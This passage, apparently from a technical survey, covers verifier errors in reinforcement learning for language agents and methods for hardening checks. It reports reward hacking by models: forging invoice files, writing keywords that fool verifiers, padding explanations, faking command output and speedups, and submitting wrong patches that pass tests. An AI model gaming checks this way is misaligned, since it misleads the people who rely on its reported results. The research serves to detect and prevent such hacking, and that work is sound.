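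Some methods, such as PPO, use a learned critic, a second model that estimates the return from each state. The advantage depends on how the result compares with this estimate, so the group's spread doesn't affect it. In Wang's one PPO run, the prediction reward did not cause a collapse and success ended at 37.5%, though there was no PPO run without the reward for comparison. Dividing by the spread across the whole batch, instead of within each group, also avoided a collapse, probably because successes on other tasks keep that spread large.

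However, using a critic doesn't prevent training from reinforcing forgery. If the critic estimates a return of 0.05 before the invoice files exist and 0.25 afterwards, the step that forges them gets an advantage of about 0.2. The critic's estimate is correct, because the developer's reward function does reward forged files.

### Crediting the step that forges

Basic GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same advantage. Many developers of long-task agents instead assign credit to individual turns, which lets training pick out the action that faked a milestone.

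Hu and colleagues compare each rollout's remaining reward at each turn with the group's average at that turn. Suppose the invoice forger creates all three files with one command in turn 3, then spends the rest of the rollout honestly trying to match the invoices, without success. The other three rollouts end as before and pass their first checks after turn 20. Up to turn 3, the forger has 0.25 left to collect and the group average is 0.119, so its advantage is +0.131. From turn 4, it has nothing left to collect and the average is 0.056, so its advantage is −0.056 until the others begin to pass their checks. Training therefore encourages the forging command and discourages the honest work that followed. If the whole rollout shared one advantage, training would have encouraged both.

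Dividing by the standard deviation makes this much stronger. The software in Wang's experiments treated each step as a separate sample and normalised over all the steps in a group, up to 200 values, so advantages could reach 7 or 9, whereas normalising over four rollout totals allows at most 1.73. If the four invoice rollouts each last 50 steps, this scheme again gives the same advantages whatever the value of λ: about +12.5 for the forging step, +3.7 for each step that honestly passes a check worth 0.3, and −0.12 for every other step.

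*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* combines both kinds of credit. One advantage compares the final outcomes of whole rollouts, and the other compares how efficiently rollouts reached the same milestone. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks with both advantages, but only 23.4% without the comparison of final outcomes, because training could reinforce actions that reached a milestone but led to failure later. On WebShop, where milestones track success more closely, removing that comparison lowered success only from 75.6% to 67.9%. But when every rollout in a group fails, the comparison of final outcomes gives zero, so it can't correct a false milestone.

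## What training experiments show about random and systematic errors

Group-relative training can amplify small differences in reward, so a developer would like to know before training whether a check's false positives will do harm. The obvious measure is the false-positive rate, the share of failed attempts that the check passes. Several research groups have tested how well such measures predict harm by training models against deliberately faulty verifiers. Some models learned almost as well as usual when a fifth of their rewards were wrong, while others lost nearly all their ability under a verifier that made few errors at the start. Whether the model's behaviour can change where the errors fall explains much of this difference.

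### Weakening the signal or redirecting it

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's errors random if they depend only on whether the answer is right. For example, a verifier might pass one wrong answer in ten, whatever the answer looks like. Errors are systematic if they depend on the problem and on what the model wrote, as when a verifier passes any wrong answer that contains a certain word.

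A short calculation shows why this matters. Let q be the share of the model's answers that are right, TPR the probability that the verifier passes a right answer, and FPR the probability that it passes a wrong one. With random errors, TPR and FPR are fixed, and the average reward is

q·TPR + (1 − q)·FPR = FPR + Jq, where J = TPR − FPR.

Youden's J is the share of right answers a verifier passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often. A verifier that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. Turning a wrong answer into a right one then raises the reward by 0.7 on average instead of 1. The signal is weaker, but the model can still raise its average reward only by being right more often.

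Now suppose the verifier passes every right answer, and also every wrong answer that contains the word "Certainly". If u is the share of wrong answers that contain the word, the average reward is

q + (1 − q)u.

A model that is right 20% of the time and writes "Certainly" in 5% of its wrong answers starts training with an average reward of 0.24 and a nearly perfect J of 0.95. It can raise its reward to 1 without getting any better at the task by always writing the word. As it does so, the false-positive rate u climbs to 1 and J falls to 0. A right answer gets 1 − u more reward than a wrong one on average, so by the end the model gets no extra reward for being accurate.

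The invoice developer's check for "reconciled" has this second kind of error, because the agent can add the word at any time. A report.csv left over from last month also causes a false pass, but it does so in every rollout, so it doesn't favour any behaviour over another.

### Training with random errors

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed how random errors affect training with GRPO. In a large group, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. They predict that wrong answers eventually die out if J is positive, with noise only delaying this, and take over if J is negative. To test this, they trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs under different amounts of random error. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

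The delay can be long on tasks where the model rarely succeeds. Suppose the verifier passes all right answers and a random 10% of wrong ones, so that J is 0.9. If the model succeeds half the time, J/σ is 1.8, instead of the 2.0 a perfect verifier would give. If it succeeds 1% of the time, J/σ is 2.9 instead of 10, because false passes make up most of the variation in reward. The same false-positive rate reduces the learning signal by about 10% in the first case and about 70% in the second. Long agent tasks are usually closer to the second case.

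In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make the best-known argument that noise is tolerable. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. In their main experiment, with probability p, they reversed every test result for all 16 rollouts in a group. They redrew the errors each time a problem came up in training.

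Late in training, the model scored 0.890 with correct rewards. With up to 20% noise, its average score stayed within 1 percentage point of that, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the data don't rule out a moderate loss. At 40% noise, the best score of each run was 8 points lower on average, and at 50% it was 30 points lower.

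The algebra explains much of this tolerance. Reversing every result in a group turns its advantages A into −A, so the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 0.2, training still pushes in the right direction with 60% of its usual strength, because the factor 1 − 2p, which is also Youden's J for this verifier, is 0.6. Reversing the results of a whole group together is about the mildest error one could choose, because no rollout can gain on the others by triggering it. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual rollouts instead, at a rate of 10%, Qwen3's best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without noise. They ran that version only twice, with different random seeds, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

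Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, are less optimistic about noise. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and reversed the reward of individual answers at random. They varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately from 0 to 50%, with 8, 16 or 32 answers per problem, and tested the models with a correct verifier. More answers per problem improved accuracy at every noise level but did not close the gap between noisy and clean training. In an extra experiment with equal false-positive and false-negative rates, the larger model did better with 64 answers per problem and 30% error rates than with 4 answers and no errors. More computation can therefore make up for noise, although it would also have improved a clean run.

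Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false negatives do more damage than false positives. A plausible reason is that a false negative removes one of the few rewards for right answers. But the formulas they fitted to their results support this conclusion only weakly, so the study doesn't give developers good reason to treat false positives as the safer error. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts accuracy 2.3 points lower with 50% false negatives alone than with 50% false positives alone. For the smaller model, it predicts accuracy 4.4 points lower with the false positives. The formula for the larger model also implies that randomly rejecting a quarter of right answers improves accuracy by about 8 points over a perfect verifier. Because each setting had only one training run, this is more likely a flaw in the fit than a real benefit.

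In a third case, the verifier makes the same mistake every time. If a problem's reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects the right answer in every rollout, so more rollouts don't average the error out. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined earlier reports that models could learn from data whose reference answers were all wrong, and found that the data still contained correct answers. A model they trained on answers that really were wrong did 8–10% worse on maths benchmarks than one trained on clean data. In a task that involves turning questions into database queries, human annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

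### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues provide the clearest comparison because they introduced both kinds of error in the same task. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models answered about 20% of problems correctly before training and about 90% after training with a correct verifier. Training lasted up to 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 problems per step. Throughout training, the researchers measured true accuracy with a correct verifier that did not affect the reward.

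| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses a fixed share of passes or failures at random | Rises more slowly, ends at a similar level |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | Rises more slowly, ends at a similar level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Rises after a much longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops rising below the normal level |
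| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Stops rising below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

Even extreme false negatives only delayed learning here, because the models found ways to avoid them. Qwen3 answered in Chinese, and OLMo3 inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector.

When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. From then on, nearly every answer earned the same reward, so the models could learn little from it.

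The two keywords had very different effects because of what the models did after writing them. A model that opened with "Certainly" then did the arithmetic as usual. The models that learned to use "python" wrote something that looked like a program, then made up its output. Training favoured this habit over doing the arithmetic because writing "python" earned a reward every time, while doing the arithmetic earned one about one time in five at first.

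This collapse contradicts the rule that a model can unlearn a task only when J is negative. The "python" verifier still passed every right answer, so its TPR was 1 and J could not fall below 0. Rad and colleagues assume in their equations that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. When some wrong answers pass every time, the model can move towards those, and a single pass rate for all wrong answers doesn't reflect that shift. Egashira and colleagues also conclude that neither the overall error rate nor Youden's J predicts the outcome well.

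One proposed measure, conditional advantage, is the average advantage, under the correct verifier, of the answers that contain a given pattern. Suppose two of four answers are right, so the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The pattern's conditional advantage is +1 if it occurs only in the two right answers, −1 if it occurs only in the two wrong ones, and 0 if it occurs in one of each.

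Egashira and colleagues then repeated the keyword experiment with many three-token phrases. When a phrase was common at the start, training collapsed if the phrase's conditional advantage was negative and plateaued if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the model learned to exploit them, while rare phrases with a positive one could spread along with correct answers. This supports the earlier expectation that an empty matching script would damage the invoice agent more than an added "reconciled", even if both checks have the same error rate.

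Another of their experiments shows that a lower false-positive rate doesn't always mean less harm. They took the verifier that accepted answers close to the right one and removed half of the accepted range, so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but accuracy ended up lower than with the full range, especially for OLMo3. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided range steadily pushed the model towards answers that were too high or too low.

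When the faulty verifier had caused a plateau, using the correct verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to restore normal learning, though more slowly. Preventing a collapse required the correct verifier on every second step. In most cases, the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with right answers.

Helff and colleagues observed the same pattern with an error that nobody had planted. They trained Olmo-3-7B on the train puzzles with the ordinary verifier, which also accepts lists of trains. For the first 250 steps, renaming the trains would hardly have changed the model's reward, but by about step 500, renaming them would have lowered the reward by about 3.5 points out of 10. A developer who audited the verifier on answers from the first half of training would have found almost no false positives.

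Longer training may also bring out such errors in larger models. Olmo-3 32B gave no lists in 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which was trained for longer with the same kind of reinforcement learning, gave 13.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Systematic errors don't always lead to exploitation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied false positives in MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems with about three tests each. A wrong program that passes these tests passes them every time, so the errors are systematic by the definition above. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests and another with a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Both groups used the same 250 problems, starting model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B) and settings, with five seeds of 400 steps each. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, publicly stating in advance how much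 loss would count as important.

That threshold was 1.5 percentage points on held-out problems, scored with the larger test set. The models trained on the weak tests ended 0.20 points behind, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap, though they collected 8.4 points more reward than the others during training. The gap also stayed below the threshold for two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta.

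Some of the extra reward went to correct programs, because the larger test set has faults of its own. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger set and found that about 48% were wrong. In 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so all the reward went to programs that the larger set rejected.

Even so, the models did not learn to produce more false positives, which made up 14.5% of rewarded programs early in training and 15.2% late. The untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. On the problem that produced false positives most persistently, all 55 wrong programs were different. The likely explanation is that each problem's weak tests missed different mistakes, so no single trick worked across problems the way one word did in the arithmetic experiments.

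The study does not rule out some harm. Training improved the models by only about 2 to 3 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be around a third of that gain. The models were also small and trained briefly. On held-out problems whose original tests were weak, the Qwen models trained on the weak tests did 1.6 points worse. This result was exploratory, depended on a few problems, and did not clearly recur in the other two models.

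These experiments suggest that both sides of the dispute over noise could be right. A model can learn well from a verifier that makes many errors if right answers still pass more often than wrong ones, if the model finds right answers often enough, and if no easy habit makes false passes much more likely. Most of the noise that Plesner and colleagues injected met all these conditions by design, but one of their verifiers may not have met the last. In that experiment, they replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3's score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it rose. They ran each judge only once and did not identify a particular exploit, but this is what one would expect if Qwen3 had learned to exploit the judge's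 errors.

File, keyword and exit-code checks often fail the last condition. An agent that learns to create an empty file can use the same trick in every task that checks for a file. The tolerance for random errors that Plesner and colleagues found is therefore little reason to accept these checks.

### Predicting the damage before training

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried to predict the effects of training from the verifier alone. They chose a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A model sees a request, such as an agent asking to use a tool, and an access policy that allows or blocks it. The model must state the decision and explain which of ten features of the request were responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The true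 reward is high if the explanation cites the features that mattered and few others.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several degraded verifiers. The exact verifier also scored every rollout, but its scores did not affect the reward. The model's true reward was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two results, they come from two seeds.

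| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Citing features that together settle the decision, with no penalty for extras | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Citing the features that mattered, with no penalty for extras | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| The right decision, whatever the explanation | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| The exact reward, but misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
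| The same, 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The same, 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| The exact reward, but can't tell certain similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The second row is the clearest case of reward hacking. On held-out requests, the verifier's reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667, so the run would have looked successful from the verifier's scores alone. The model had learned to pad its explanations. By the end it cited an average of 7.5 features in one run and 8.6 in the other, and in one example it cited eight when only three had determined the outcome.

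The verifier that rewarded only the right decision failed differently. The model almost always got the decision right, so nearly every rollout earned the full reward, leaving few differences in reward to learn from. Training received no signal in 137 of the 150 steps.

Random misreading did about as much damage as padding once the chance of misreading each feature reached 15%. With ten features, that rate means about 80% of rollouts contain at least one misreading (1 − 0.85¹⁰). These errors are also not purely random in the sense defined above, because their effect on the score depends on what the explanation cites. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that random errors only slow learning. The model's true reward was still higher than the noisy verifier reported, whereas with padding it was lower.

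Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones, and compared them in pairs. They calculated selection error, the share of pairs in which the verifier gives the worse explanation the higher score, with ties counting as half. A verifier that checks only the decision produces mostly ties, so its selection error is close to 0.5.

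Selection error alone doesn't rank the verifiers by damage. The decision-only verifier had by far the highest selection error but did less harm than padding, because it rarely gave the model a training signal. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiplied selection error by the share of training steps that carried a signal, which a short trial run can estimate. They also separated generous verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, from strict ones, which score them too low. The shortfall in true reward, compared with exact training, was about 1.81 times this product for generous verifiers and 0.77 times for strict ones. They fitted these multipliers to 13 finished runs, so the close fit doesn't yet show that the formula can predict new ones.

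Repeating the experiment with different software and hardware and a second model reproduced only part of the result. Rewarding explanations that merely settled the decision reduced performance in all ten new runs, clearly in seven. Generous verifiers again did more damage than strict ones for a given selection error. But the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and the multipliers fell to 0.57 and 0.18. Changes in the number of trained parameters, numerical precision and amount of training did not explain the difference. The audit may therefore help a developer choose between verifiers, but it can't yet predict how much a verifier will reduce performance.

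It may seem odd that selection error was informative here when Youden's J was not in the arithmetic experiments. For a check that only passes or fails, the two contain the same information. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the selection error is

FPR(1 − TPR) + ½[TPR·FPR + (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR)] = (1 − J)/2.

The audit's advantage therefore comes from which answers it includes. Measured on the untrained model's answers, the "Certainly" verifier has a J of 0.95 and a selection error of 0.025. If an auditor writes "Certainly" into half of the wrong answers, J falls to 0.5 and the selection error rises to 0.25. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations in their audit, so it could show that padding was rewarded. An auditor who had not thought of padding would have missed this, which is one reason to have an agent attack the check in addition to auditing it.

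Zhang used a different audit method, drawing 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counting how many of those that passed the original tests failed the larger set. These counts predicted well which problems would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean a perfect match in order). The method worked because the models kept making the mistakes they had made from the start. If they had learned a new trick halfway through training, as Olmo-3-7B did with the train puzzles, the untrained model's answers would have been little help in predicting false positives.

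### From final rewards to milestones

Almost all of these experiments corrupted the reward for a final answer, while Arunkumar and colleagues corrupted the reward for an explanation. None introduced random and systematic errors into the milestone checks of a long agent task while a separate strict verifier determined the main reward. Research on noisy labels in reward machines is closer to the milestone setting, but has mostly studied errors that the agent has no reason to seek out.

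A small code-repair experiment, done as coursework at Stanford in 2026, added rewards for intermediate events. A language model with fixed weights wrote the code, while a tiny network with about 7,000 parameters chose among eight actions, such as editing, writing a test, running the tests or stopping. Stopping with all the visible tests passing earned a reward of 1. A second version of the reward added small bonuses and penalties. The first test run after each edit earned 0.02, a valid new test earned 0.05, and a new test that caught an existing bug earned another 0.10.

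With the bonuses, all five seeds ended with a success rate of zero on 29 held-out problems, compared with a typical rate of 74% without them. Early in training, four of the five had solved 80–90% of a smaller sample. The network trained with bonuses ran tests on 31% of its steps and stopped on 4%, and its attempts averaged 14.5 steps out of 20. A comparison version with no bonuses but a small penalty for computation ran tests on 8% of its steps, stopped on 19% and averaged 5.2 steps.

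The events in this experiment may have been real, since a network that gets the bonus for running tests has run them. The problem was that the bonuses were not differences of a potential, so they did not cancel when the network repeatedly edited and tested. Seven new tests that each caught a bug would together earn 1.05, more than a finished repair. The experiment was tiny, with about 4,000 training steps per seed and only one set of bonuses, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how common it is.

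For milestone potentials that stay in the return, the arithmetic experiments are probably the better guide in groups where every attempt fails. GRPO cancels the coefficient in those groups, so the milestone checks determine the whole update, as the faulty verifier did for Egashira and colleagues. In a group with a success, the strict verifier also affects the update, somewhat like the correct verifier that they used on some steps. At a 1% success rate and 24 rollouts per group, about one group in five contains a success. In their experiments, using the correct verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to repair a plateau, but preventing a collapse took one step in two. The comparison is loose, since the strict verifier and the milestone checks contribute rewards in the same group instead of being used on separate steps. Still, it suggests that a strict verifier could keep a harmless trick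 like an added keyword from stopping progress, though it might not be enough against a trick that replaces the work.

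## Testing checks and rewriting them to read the task state

A strict verifier may not outweigh a bad milestone check, so developers need to find bad checks before training starts. The most direct way is to try to pass each check without doing the work.

The invoice developer could first test an agent that does nothing. Φ stays at 0, so the checks look sound, though the same test would return 0.3 if last month's report.csv were still in the folder. Next, the developer could submit an empty report, an empty summary and an empty script. An empty shell script exits with code 0, so Φ rises to 0.7, and writing "reconciled" in the summary raises it to 1. These tests take minutes, need no language model, and would show that the invoice checks measure almost none of the actual work.

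Some benchmark designers accept a task only if it passes the do-nothing test. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 20 very long software projects, such as rewriting Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, in another programming language. It includes a project only if a reference solution passes and an agent that takes no action fails. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) chains 5 to 15 programming jobs together, each starting from the code the agent left after the previous one. An agent that does nothing hands back the old code, so each job's tests include cases that the old code fails. Developers should test milestone checks the same way, by starting an idle agent from a state where the earlier milestones are complete and confirming that it fails the next check.

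### Asking a model to cheat

Simple probes find only the shortcuts the developer has thought of, but a language model told to cheat can find others. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents without solving them. The models saw the task description but not the verifier's code.

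The models passed 4,848 times. A language-model judge read these attempts to separate real solutions from hacks, and classed 75% as hacks. The hacks came from 323 tasks, or 16% of the total. Zhong and colleagues checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no errors. They released the tasks, with 3,632 recorded hacks, as a dataset called Terminal Wrench.

In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions that the standard xrandr command would list. One hack replaced xrandr with a script that printed the three resolutions. Another installed empty software packages with the right names, and a third started a dummy process that looked like the display program. Blocking the fake command would not have prevented the other two hacks.

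The 16% figure is the share of tasks that at least one model could hack when told to, so it doesn't show how often agents cheat unprompted. It probably understates how many of the verifiers are exploitable, since the attackers couldn't read their code. Of the 323 hackable tasks, 238 came from one benchmark, SETA. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is more widely used, 13 of 89 tasks were hackable.

### Wrong patches that pass

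An attacker can also submit a plausible wrong answer without tampering with the test machinery. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses open-source Python projects' tests to check whether agents have fixed reported bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches intended to behave wrongly but still pass the tests. For 14 of 49 tasks, at least one did.

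This is the source of the claim that 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accept an incorrect patch, but Rajan tested only 49 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. All 14 hackable tasks came from two projects, astropy and django. Even if the 49 tasks were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 18% to 42%. Rajan also counted any patch that passed the project's tests as a successful exploit, so the claim that each patch was wrong depends largely on the model having followed its instructions.

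The rate depends on how many rounds the attacker gets. One round of patches broke 9 of the 49 tasks, and two more rounds, in which the model could learn from its failures, broke another 5. On R2E-Gym, a similar collection of tasks for training, a single round broke 4 of 16.

Rajan then looked at 134 public sets of results on SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that human developers had rated as equally difficult, pass rates were 14 percentage points higher on the hackable tasks than on the others. Weak tests may have let wrong patches through, but tasks with weak tests could also be easier in ways the ratings missed. The reported interval of 12 to 16 points is too narrow because all 134 systems attempted the same 49 tasks, and a different set might have given a different gap.

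### Alternating attack and repair

Developers often repair a check only after an agent has exploited it, as happened with the style check in Gaia2. Zhong and colleagues automate the repair and run it in advance. In each round, a hacker model gets up to three attempts to pass the verifier without solving the task. If it succeeds, a fixer model edits the verifier to block the exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the program keeps the edit only if the solver passes. Otherwise, the fixer could stop every attack by rejecting everything. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or the rounds run out.

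Two additions made the attacks broader. Fixers shared their repairs between tasks that used the same testing software, and the hacker could read the verifier's code. Access to the code mattered on KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors. The verifier computes speedup by dividing a reference program's running time by the submission's. A hacker that had read this code slowed down the reference program and scored a 93,862-fold speedup. None of 49 attacks on the same task without access to the code found this trick.

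Gemini 3 Flash played both the hacker and the fixer. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then tested the results by attacking them, sometimes with a description of a known exploit and sometimes with no hints.

| Verifier | Hinted attacks that pass | Unhinted attacks that pass | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| KernelBench, after the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
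| KernelBench, after the loop and a further repair | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, original | 50% | 39% | 76% |
| Terminal Bench, after the loop | 39% | 17% | 65% |

On KernelBench, the loop produced a verifier that rejected every honest attempt. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues had used one fixed reference solution as the solver. That solution never called the standard function for compiling custom code, so nobody noticed when the fixer's edits blocked the function. They then showed a fixer the honest solutions that had failed, and it relaxed two of the defences. This worked on the final verifier, but when the same change was made to the verifier from round 5, 61% of unhinted attacks succeeded again.

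The 0% attack rate is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the verifier. The attackers could not adapt to each version, as an agent in training would. The loop's own hacker did adapt, and it was still finding new exploits when the run ended. A weak attacker can also make a flawed verifier look robust. When the hacker could not read the verifier and the fixers did not share repairs, the loop classified the verifier as robust after two rounds, although 52% of hinted attacks still passed.

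The Terminal Bench tasks differ more from one another, and the gains there were smaller. Honest attempts passed less often after the repairs because some of them ruled out valid solutions. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added tests that compared the agent's gradients with a reference. These tests blocked agents that faked evidence of a finished calculation, but they also failed agents that had legitimately changed the function they were optimising.

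For training, the trade-off still looks favourable. Honest work by Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about twice as often as an unhinted attack before the verifier was hardened, and about four times as often afterwards. But this ratio depends on the model solving most of the tasks. If an agent solved only 5% of them and could attack as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, its attacks would still pass the hardened verifier several times as often as its honest work.

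Repaired tests need testing too. Rajan had a model write new tests to catch the wrong patches in 11 tasks, and a language-model judge approved the repairs for 10 of them. Rajan then ran eight of the approved tests, and six failed on the correct patch. One of the six required a function for encoding HTML characters to decode them.

To fix this, Rajan ran each new test on the correct patch before asking the judge about it. This rejected 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. With retries, the process produced approved repairs for 9 of the 11 tasks. The runs confirmed that these tests accept the correct patch, but the only evidence that they catch the wrong one is still the judge's opinion.

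### Building the answer before the task

A developer who attacks a check and patches each flaw can still end up with a proxy check. Hu and colleagues avoid this by building each task from a hidden correct solution, which they call a latent world. The program that generates a task lists the defects in advance, writes the latent world out as ordinary files, confirms that it can recover the world exactly from those files, and only then applies the defects. The agent can therefore still work out the answer from the damaged files.

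In one of their examples, which resembles the invoice task, an agent has to reconstruct a fictitious company's accounts from several filings. In the hidden world, the company ended 2025 with $246 million in cash. The original annual report gives $239 million, an amendment gives $243 million, and a data feed refiled with the amendment gives $246 million. A policy document specifies which source takes precedence. A check that only looked for a cash figure would pass with any of the three, but the grader compares the figure with the hidden accounts. It also compares the agent's list of conflicts between sources with the conflicts the program planted.

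In the retail data task, the scorer gives partial credit for the rows of a half-built database that match the hidden world, so it doesn't need to check for signs of progress such as whether a file exists.

### Capping credit at the weakest prerequisite

Hu and colleagues also limit each milestone's credit by the milestones it depends on. For each milestone v, a scorer cᵥ(s) compares the workspace s with the hidden world and returns a number from 0 to 1. The credit for v is the lowest score among v and all its direct and indirect prerequisites:

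c̃ᵥ(s) = min cᵤ(s), taken over u = v and every prerequisite u of v.

The potential is the weighted sum of these capped scores,

Φ(s) = Σ wᵥ c̃ᵥ(s),

where the weights add up to 1.

The cap can't fix the original invoice checks. The forged files pass all three, so every score and every minimum is 1, and Φ is still 1. The developer first has to change what the checks read.

Suppose a program generates a month of payments, records which invoice each one settles, and writes the invoice and bank files from that record. The new pipeline check runs the agent's script in a clean container on a second generated month and returns the fraction of invoices the script handles correctly. The report check returns the same fraction for report.csv. The summary check gives half its credit for stating the number of invoices and half for stating the total value of the unmatched ones. The report depends on the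 pipeline, and the summary depends on the report. The weights stay at 0.4 for the pipeline and 0.3 for each of the others.

An empty report and a script that does nothing now score 0. But a forger can count the invoices in the folder without matching any, so a slightly better forged summary still scores 0.5. The cap removes this last bit of credit:

| Attempt | Φ, original checks | Φ, new checks | Φ, new checks with the cap |
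|---|---|---|---|
| Forges all three files | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Writes a script that handles 80% of invoices correctly | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Matches every invoice correctly by hand, without a script | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The forger's shaping reward falls from 0.25 to 0, the same as for an agent that did nothing. The honest but incomplete attempt keeps 0.71, because its summary gives the correct number of invoices but the wrong unmatched value.

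In the last row, a badly chosen prerequisite makes Φ 0 for work done by hand. The strict verifier accepts that work because it compares only the submitted matches. An agent that had matched 90% of the invoices by hand would also earn nothing. If the developer removes the report's dependence on the pipeline, work done by hand earns 0.6 again and the forger still gets 0. Even then, Φ is below 1 for work that the strict verifier accepts, which Hu and colleagues don't allow. To fix this, the developer would have to drop the pipeline milestone or make the strict verifier require a script.

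The cap also spreads scoring errors. If the clean container lacks a library that the agent's script needs, the pipeline scores 0, so the report and summary lose their credit too. Hu and colleagues did not train a model without the cap for comparison, so the cap's effect on learning is unknown.

### The rules a task has to pass

Hu and colleagues admit a task to their collection only if it passes eight automatic tests, which they call gates. The original invoice checks would fail at least four of them:

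| Gate | What it requires | How the original invoice checks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit resistance | 14 cheating strategies all score 0 | Three empty files bring Φ to 0.7 |
| Reward causality | Damaging the work behind a component lowers its score | Deleting every row of a correct report leaves its 0.3 intact |
| Progress validity | Φ is between 0 and 1 for partly correct work, rises to 1 along a reference solution and falls when the agent destroys work | Φ reaches 1 before the agent has matched an invoice |
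| Metamorphic invariance | Rewrites that keep the meaning keep the grade, and outdated outputs fail | "Matched" in place of "reconciled" loses 0.3, and last month's report passes |

The reward causality gate is easy to copy even without a hidden world. It starts from a finished, passing workspace s*, applies a change μ that damages whatever a component c is supposed to reward, and requires

c(μ(s*)) < c(s*).

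For the invoice pipeline, μ could reverse the matching rule inside the script. The script would still exit with code 0, so the exit-code check would fail the test. This test finds proxies that a forgery might miss, because it measures whether the check responds to the work at all.

Another gate runs two separately written solvers and rejects the task if their outputs differ at all, because any difference is taken to mean that the instructions are ambiguous. Neither solver shares code with the verifier, so their agreement is evidence about the task as well as the grader. However, coding agents helped write the solvers, verifiers and scorers, and similar models can misread the same instruction in the same way, so agreement between these programs is weaker evidence than agreement between two people would be. The remaining gates require that the scorer and the strict verifier use separate code,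 that different random seeds produce distinct tasks, and that the files the agent receives contain no private answers.

The 14 cheating strategies include empty output, the smallest output in the right format, a copy of the input, answers memorised from one version of the task, and attempts to read files outside the workspace. All of them must score 0 under both the progress scorer and the strict verifier. This is a much higher standard than most milestone checks meet, but it covers only the listed strategies. Hu and colleagues also applied the strategies to the untouched starting files, so the test might miss an exploit that depends on a partial honest solution, such as a forged total that looks right because the table is correct.

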